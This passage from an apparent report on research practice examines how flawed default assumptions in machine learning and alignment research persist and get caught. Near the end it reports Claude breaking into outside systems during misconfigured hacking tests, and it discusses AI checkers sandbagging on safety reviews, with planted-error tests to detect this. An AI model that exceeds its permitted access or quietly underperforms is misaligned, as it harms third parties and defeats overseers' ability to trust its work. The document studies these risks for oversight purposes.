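| Simulated annotator | How it judges a pair | Choice between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total reward | Car A |
| Random | Uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 | Car A 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time | Car A 90% of the time |
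| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to rewards near the end of the clip | Car A |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a positive threshold | No answer |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close | Car A or a tie, depending on the threshold |

None of the six prefers car B except by accident, because each starts from the rewards inside the clip. A method that assumed preferences depend on regret would be at a disadvantage on this benchmark, however well it described people. The bias can also favour regret-based methods. Hejna and colleagues tested theirs mainly on preferences that a program had generated from regret.

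B-Pref was still an improvement. Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms did fairly well when the annotator's answers were correct but often did poorly with the random and mistaken annotators, a weakness that testing with a perfect annotator had hidden. Both algorithms assume the formula that the random annotator follows, so an algorithm can share an assumption with a test and still score poorly. However, such a test can't show how much worse the algorithm would do if the assumption were false.

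Simulations that satisfy a method's assumptions are more informative when the method fails than when it succeeds. Sparse autoencoders did badly even on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which fitted the autoencoders' assumption exactly. Success on the same data would have been weak evidence that they work on real networks.

### Objections from outside and inside the field

Many papers never mention the old objections, probably because reinforcement learning is separate from economics and psychology. But researchers can also ignore objections from within their own field. In Greenberg's network, two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones.

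Machine learning researchers have neglected critics in their own field too. In *Position Paper*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) list warnings about the field's experiments that go back to a 1988 editorial. They attribute the neglect mainly to a general lack of awareness of what good experiments require, and say that pressure to publish positive results makes it worse.

Old objections also don't show how much the error matters in a new use. For instance, a developer couldn't tell from Debreu's counterexample how many near-duplicates a robot will meet, and could reasonably have used the formula anyway after reading it. For 15 years, researchers in the field lacked a measurement on people doing the kind of task that interested them, and Debreu could not have supplied one in 1960.

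### What reviewers reward

Most comparisons between methods appear in papers that introduce one of them. Herrmann and colleagues argue that such comparisons usually favour the new method, partly because its inventors know it better than its rivals. They cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets and measures used. They also agree with an earlier complaint that reviewers often ask experimental papers for a practical improvement or a theoretical justification. A study that only checks a default may offer neither.

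In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how heavily researchers rely on the same datasets. They used a public catalogue of papers to calculate a Gini coefficient for each task, such as recognising faces. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, which is the value for a task with five datasets if their shares of use are 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5%. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

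*DataFinder* (2023) found a similar pattern in a different collection of papers. In every field, more than half of the papers using public datasets used at least one of the five most popular.

These figures show that researchers share data, so they probably also share the assumptions built into it. They are not evidence that concentrated fields take longer to test their assumptions, and language research fits that idea poorly. Koch and colleagues found that concentration rose more slowly in language research, where researchers more often created datasets for their own tasks, yet several of the eight assumptions became entrenched in work on language models. Their data also end in 2021, before most of the work on language models.

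Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give a broader history based on interviews and computational analysis. They argue that AI research has become a monoculture devoted to ever-larger deep learning models, which has achieved a great deal but made little progress on problems such as explainability and environmental impact. They think its success challenges the belief that science needs basic, exploratory research to advance, so they do not treat it simply as a failure. Because their history covers only one field, it cannot establish what would have happened without benchmarks.

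### The case for shared defaults

If every team used its own model of human choice, nobody could tell whether a better result came from a new algorithm or a different model of people. Shared datasets also let small groups take part without paying to collect data. Koch and colleagues note that a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. Hardt writes that benchmarks did work, although they "shouldn't have".

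Testing assumptions also takes time and money. A researcher who checks every assumption before using it will never finish, and many checks need human participants. B-Pref was created because running every candidate algorithm with real annotators would be too slow and expensive.

Several of the assumptions in the table were arguably good enough for their main uses, so replacing them earlier would have brought modest gains.

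Researchers could not tell harmless defaults from harmful ones until they ran the tests. The uses of the models also changed after the defaults were set, from short clips to long tasks and from single answers to assistants that remember their users.

The effort of switching seems to affect whether practice changes. The one clear "yes" in the table required a single line of code, while replacing the Bradley-Terry model takes more work for a small gain. Obvious harm can also prompt people to switch despite the effort. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how audits found offensive labels in ImageNet and harmful images, including non-consensual pornography, in similar collections. The curators then removed a large part of ImageNet and withdrew all of TinyImages, another dataset.

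### Errors of proof, code, fact and scope

The best-of-n formula was based on an incorrect proof. One counterexample was enough to refute the formula, and no later experiment can reverse that result. Researchers can find such errors by checking the derivation, without data or special equipment.

People find coding errors, such as the division by length, by comparing a program with the intended formula or with another program. They also need to know which version is right, and Liger's contributors probably picked the wrong one. Rising rewards and plausible scores are poor evidence that the code is correct, because training can succeed despite a mistake.

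Assumptions about how people choose, judge and change are factual claims that only studies of people can test. Such assumptions can be partly true, and a single experiment rarely establishes how far they hold, as the conflicting studies of circular preferences show. Claims about how networks represent concepts are also factual, but researchers can run the same network thousands of times, which may be partly why they tested sparse autoencoders so soon.

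An error of scope occurs when people apply a sound result outside the conditions where it holds. Examples are trusting an error margin at a new hospital when it was calculated for i.i.d. data, and expecting gains on Qwen to carry over to other models. Researchers find such errors by repeating a test in a new setting, but a failure in one setting does not show where else the result will fail.

The kinds overlap, since researchers who applied the best-of-n formula to text also made an error of scope.

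### Cases chosen because they failed

All eight assumptions are in this report because somebody found a problem with them. They cannot show how often default assumptions fail, because the number that researchers have used without trouble is unknown.

Citation, shared code and benchmarks spread correct formulas as well as wrong ones. To show that one of these channels makes errors last longer, a researcher would have to compare defaults that spread through it with defaults that did not, and include defaults that turned out to be right.

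Published criticism has the same limitation. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They followed citations from well-known critiques and kept only work mainly about these shortcomings. Because of this selection, their review shows that concern has grown and which problems critics raise, but not what share of benchmarks are unsound.

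The record has two gaps that bias it in opposite directions. Researchers have little incentive to publish a test that finds a default adequate, which makes defaults look worse than they are. A table of failures also omits defaults that nobody has tested, however wrong they are. The lags likewise cover only assumptions that someone eventually tested.

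## Research practices that catch such errors earlier

Errors of proof, code, fact and scope need different checks, and a practice that finds one kind can miss the others. For example, a team that repeats an experiment exactly will also repeat any false assumption behind it. There is reasonable evidence that several practices find errors, but much less that any of them leads researchers to abandon false assumptions sooner, because showing that would require comparing two fields, or two periods, that differ mainly in whether researchers used the practice.

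### A small test before the method

Researchers can check a factual assumption most directly by collecting some real data before they build a method on it. They may need only a little data if they pick cases where rival assumptions predict different behaviour. For the two cars near a wall, the partial return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the regret model predicts that almost nobody will. If a researcher asked five people, the probability under the partial return model that all five would prefer the other car is 0.27⁵, or about 1 in 700.

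Five answers about one pair of clips are enough to cast doubt on an assumption, but not to establish how people judge behaviour in general. Even Knox and colleagues' experiment with 50 people covered only one game. Such experiments become much harder to run when the judges have to be experts, or when the behaviour takes months to appear, as changes in values do.

Such a test also does not show how much the error matters. Partial return, for example, described people's preferences poorly but still produced good policies once there were enough comparisons.

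### Changing the assumption on purpose

Sensitivity analysis addresses that second question. A researcher generates artificial data under a different assumption, runs the method unchanged, and measures how much the conclusion changes. Hong and colleagues did this for models of human choice. The analysis needs only computing time, so a team can do it before recruiting participants.

Research on model collapse shows how much can depend on one assumption. Model collapse is the predicted decline of language and image models as they train on material that earlier models produced. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several prominent papers, including one in *Nature* in 2024, predicted a swift decline. In these papers, each new model was trained only on the output of the one before it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 entirely on text from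 GPT-4.

The engineer's temperature readings can illustrate the difference. Suppose she estimates the average morning temperature from 100 readings, with an expected squared error of v. She then generates 100 artificial readings around her estimate, as widely spread as the real ones, and a colleague estimates the average from those alone. The colleague inherits her error and adds a new one of the same size, so the expected squared error is 2v. After n generations it is

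replacing the data each time: n × v

Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier readings and adds 100 artificial ones. The second batch is half of the data, so its error counts half as much, or a quarter as much once squared. The third batch adds a ninth, and so on:

keeping all the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × v

If each generation's data replace the earlier data, the error after ten generations is 10v, where v is the error after one generation. If the earlier data are kept, the error is only 1.55v after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found that language models also stopped deteriorating when the earlier data were kept.

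Schaeffer and Gerstgrasser worked on both this critique and the 2025 paper that praises it, so they are not neutral judges. The *Nature* paper had also tried keeping a tenth of the original data and found only a minor decline. Both sides' calculations can be right, since they disagree about how companies will train future models, which no simulation can settle. A researcher also cannot use sensitivity analysis to test an assumption she has not noticed.

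### Simple baselines and several kinds of model

A baseline is a simple method that a new one ought to beat. If the baseline does equally well, there is less reason to believe the assumption behind the new method. Much of the evidence in the 2025 tests of sparse autoencoders came from comparisons with baselines. Repeating an experiment on an unrelated family of models catches results that don't generalize, such as gains that appear only on Qwen.

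In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those.

Winning a prize does not mean a paper is free of such errors. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper on training private models with condensed data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others replied that the technique was no more private than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than the result it was supposed to prove.

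Running a simple baseline usually takes little compute, but tuning it fairly takes work that the inventor of a new method has no incentive to do. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimiser, an algorithm for training networks, that appeared to beat a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who noticed reported it on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying that the field would not value one. Testing on several model families takes more compute because the experiments must be repeated for each family.

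### Comparing code with the formula

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on an input with a known correct output. To test PPO's objective, a programmer could use one response with a single token and another with three, setting every ratio and advantage to 1. The responses should contribute 1 and 3 under the published sum, but code that divides by each response's length gives 1 and 1. This test would therefore have exposed the mismatch that Liu and colleagues found in five repositories.

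A test that checks code against its formula needs inputs that would expose an error. TRL's importance-sampling error vanishes when all the tokens in a response have the same ratio, so a test with every ratio at 1 would miss it. The expected answer also has to be calculated directly from the formula, whereas Liger's contributors relied on another library. Such a test can't find a mistake in the formula itself. GRPO's published objective includes the division by length, so code that divides by length would pass.

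*More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) looked for signs of good practice in code from the three leading machine learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. Of 1,008 repositories linked from ICML's 2024 papers, 95% had an introductory file, but only about 39% had one of the two standard files that list the other software a program needs. Few had automated tests, and only about a quarter could be installed as a package. Without a package, people copy the code they want, and someone who finds a mistake has to correct every copy.

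The survey searched for file names, so it could not show whether any test compared the code with a published objective, or whether tested code had fewer errors. Wolter and Veeramacheneni also concede that tests which train a network are slow, expensive and partly random, and that teams racing each other to publish save time by skipping them. These objections apply less to a test of one formula on four tokens, which takes a fraction of a second.

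### Checklists and preregistration

NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. They must state whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions and a complete proof. Under the guidance on limitations, they should also consider how well their results would hold if strong assumptions failed, such as independence or a well-specified model. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and 18 other researchers published REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in other fields. One of its eight parts deals with data leakage.

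A checklist takes an author an hour or two and catches omissions. It does not test whether a stated assumption is true, and authors can tick a box without doing the work. After NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three-quarters, but the conference had also begun asking for code directly. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found that NeurIPS papers were no more likely than ICML or ICLR papers to include the software lists that NeurIPS requests. When Stiennon and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS in 2020, a checklist covering assumptions and proofs already existed, but the paper gave the best-of-n formula in a footnote without either.

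Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results, which makes it hard to choose whichever analysis looks best. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept on the basis of the plan. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so preregistration may not account for the whole difference.

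Preregistration is better suited to testing an assumption directly than to open-ended invention. Even in a direct test, a plan can commit researchers to the wrong comparison. If Kantamneni and colleagues had preregistered their first baselines for sparse autoencoders, they would have had to depart from the plan to find their mistake.

### Independent replication

Rerunning the original code confirms little more than that it produced the reported numbers. Writing new code from the paper's description can reveal a mismatch between the formula and the program, and collecting new data, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, tests whether a result holds more widely. None of these would have exposed the error in the best-of-n formula, because another team could have reproduced the same curves using the same wrong values for the divergence.

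Replicating a paper from scratch takes a lot of work. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reimplement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. He chose papers that interested him, so the figure may not hold for the whole field. An attempt can also fail because the paper left out a detail, even if its result was right.

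Alignment researchers have particular reason to want such checks, since they often need to show that something dangerous will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for five good practices in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
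| Meets a standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets a standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

When a sample of n papers contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For ten papers that is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. For 30 papers it is still 11.4%.

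Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. But he coded all ten papers himself and had no comparison group, so the pilot doesn't show that alignment research does worse than the rest of machine learning. The measure is also harsh, because it counts only a replication, outside audit or external attack that the paper itself cites, and most replications come after publication. The 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders would still count as unverified, even though several teams tested the method in 2025. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

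Navaie proposes a code of conduct called ECAISA, with eight duties for anyone who publishes a claim about alignment:

- Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, except where release would be dangerous.
- Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
- Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
- Commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim.
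- Maintain datasets and models so that others can use them.
- Publish critics' reports alongside the paper.
- Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
- Label speculation as speculation, and appoint people to argue the other side.

The register comes closest to dealing with entrenched assumptions, because Navaie also wants researchers to document every modelling choice. Reviewers would score each duty as absent, partial or met. In a trial on eight papers, the scoring had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that people can apply the code consistently, but not that high-scoring papers are more often right.

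The burden would be heavy, especially for hostile replication, and would fall first on those who adopted the code before their rivals did. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that conferences, funders and laboratories must solve together.

### A place to publish refutations

Finding an error does little good if other researchers don't hear about it. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that readers can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet. They argue that machine learning conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can retract a paper and no standard way to attach a correction.

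They also cite a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The online journal *Distill* published a critique of the paper that has 2% as many citations. The gap is less surprising given that the critique was a short comment, one of several that *Distill* published together with a reply from the original team. Such comments rarely attract many citations, even when everybody in the area has read them.

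Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Reviewers would judge whether a submission was rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised. The original authors would take part in the review. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce but rest on a doubtful assumption, such as those on model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is more practical than improving ordinary peer review, in which volunteers have a few weeks to read each paper and NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

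Sceptics can reply that conferences already accept important refutations, as ICML did with Beirami and colleagues' paper. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under attack, and sometimes have ties to it. A special track could also encourage petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be wrong. One team that attacked a defence against adversarial examples later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

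None of the three conferences had adopted the proposal by December 2026. NeurIPS published it in its 2025 position paper track, where Schaeffer and colleagues made their case to the people who would have to act on it. NeurIPS added an official reproducibility track for 2026, which it describes in *MLRC 2026*. The track grew out of a challenge that Joelle Pineau started in 2018 to get researchers to reproduce published results. The organisers welcome failed reproductions as much as successful ones, and they acknowledge that the field's emphasis on novelty gives people little reason to do this work.

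The new track differs from the proposal in ways that affect entrenched assumptions. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and does not appear in the conference proceedings. It must also examine work published in 2025 or later, which excludes the papers that introduced the best-of-n formula, the Bradley-Terry loss for deep networks and sparse autoencoders. A study could still examine a recent paper that relies on these methods.

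NeurIPS has also widened its datasets track to cover evaluation as a subject of research, including the assumptions behind a measurement. ICML listed no track for refutations in 2026, and ICLR lists none for 2027. ICML did name replicability among its 2026 topics, and it began publishing the reviews of every accepted paper. Readers can now see the doubts that reviewers raised, but not those raised later.

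### Forums and outside reviewers

Much criticism in AI safety appears on web forums. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have formed a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

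Forum review is quick and open to anyone. Google DeepMind's team could post its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders without first turning them into a conference paper. But nobody has to review a post, and the people who do often share the author's assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point, that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world. Commenters can also focus on trivial matters. When somebody posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' paper to LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, all three comments were about how hard the abstract was to read.

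A company's claims about its own models need a different kind of scrutiny, since outsiders lack the evidence to check them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, METR obtained unpublished evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its report accordingly.

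Outside reviewers can question the reasons for a conclusion even when they agree with it. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Since abilities are growing quickly, a conclusion that depends on their limits may not hold for long.

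Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access to its systems.

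When METR was given more access, more of the evidence was kept secret. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

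SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it does more than approve what it is given, but they do not answer the point about authority, because Anthropic is free to continue as before after a critical review.

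Preparing material for an outside reader can expose errors that an internal search missed. Anthropic ran tests of hacking ability in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake connected some of the tests to the real internet, and Claude broke into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The assumption that the tests had no internet access had been wrong since at least January, and Anthropic could have tested it directly by trying to load a web page.

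### AI models as checkers

AI models can greatly reduce the work that several of these checks require. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 suspected mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). Most were minor, though some could affect how readers interpret the results. The checker found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021.

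The 83% measures how often the checker's alarms were right, not how many errors it missed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. That model is now old, and later models may miss far fewer.

The more errors a checker misses, the less a clean report lowers the chance that a derivation is wrong. Suppose 30% of derivations like the one under review contain a serious error, and the checker never raises a false alarm. If it catches 21% of those errors, a clean report lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to 25%. If it catches 90%, the chance falls to 4%.

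Machine-checked proofs give much firmer assurance about mathematics. They are written in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. To prove the best-of-n formula this way, someone would have had to state the condition that no single answer has a probability above zero, and would almost certainly have noticed that language models violate it. Writing such proofs by hand is extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems have been able to do some of this work since at least 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, after people had translated the problems into that language. But a proof covers only the statement that somebody chose to prove, so Lean can be used to check what follows from the Bradley-Terry model but not whether people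 choose as the model assumes.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew tenfold in less than ten years, much faster than the number of qualified reviewers, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. ICLR's organisers suggest that researchers can now perhaps finish a project in half the time it took five years ago, partly thanks to AI coding assistants. They have asked experienced researchers for "slow science" and urged newcomers not to submit until they are sure that everything in a paper is correct. A checker that raised 5.9 alarms per paper would raise about 160,000 on the submissions that NeurIPS received in 2025, and people would have to work out which were false.

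A checker might also do less than its best without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether sandbagging by its models could lead to catastrophic harm, and judges that it could probably limit such harm. If a model held back mainly on safety research, a report of no errors in an alignment paper would be weaker evidence that the paper is sound than the same report on other work.

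Anthropic already asks Claude for this kind of review, and the same risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. Researchers who rely on an AI reviewer can plant known errors in the documents it reads and count how many it reports. They can also plant the same errors in safety work and in other work, then compare the counts to check for the kind of gap that OpenAI found.
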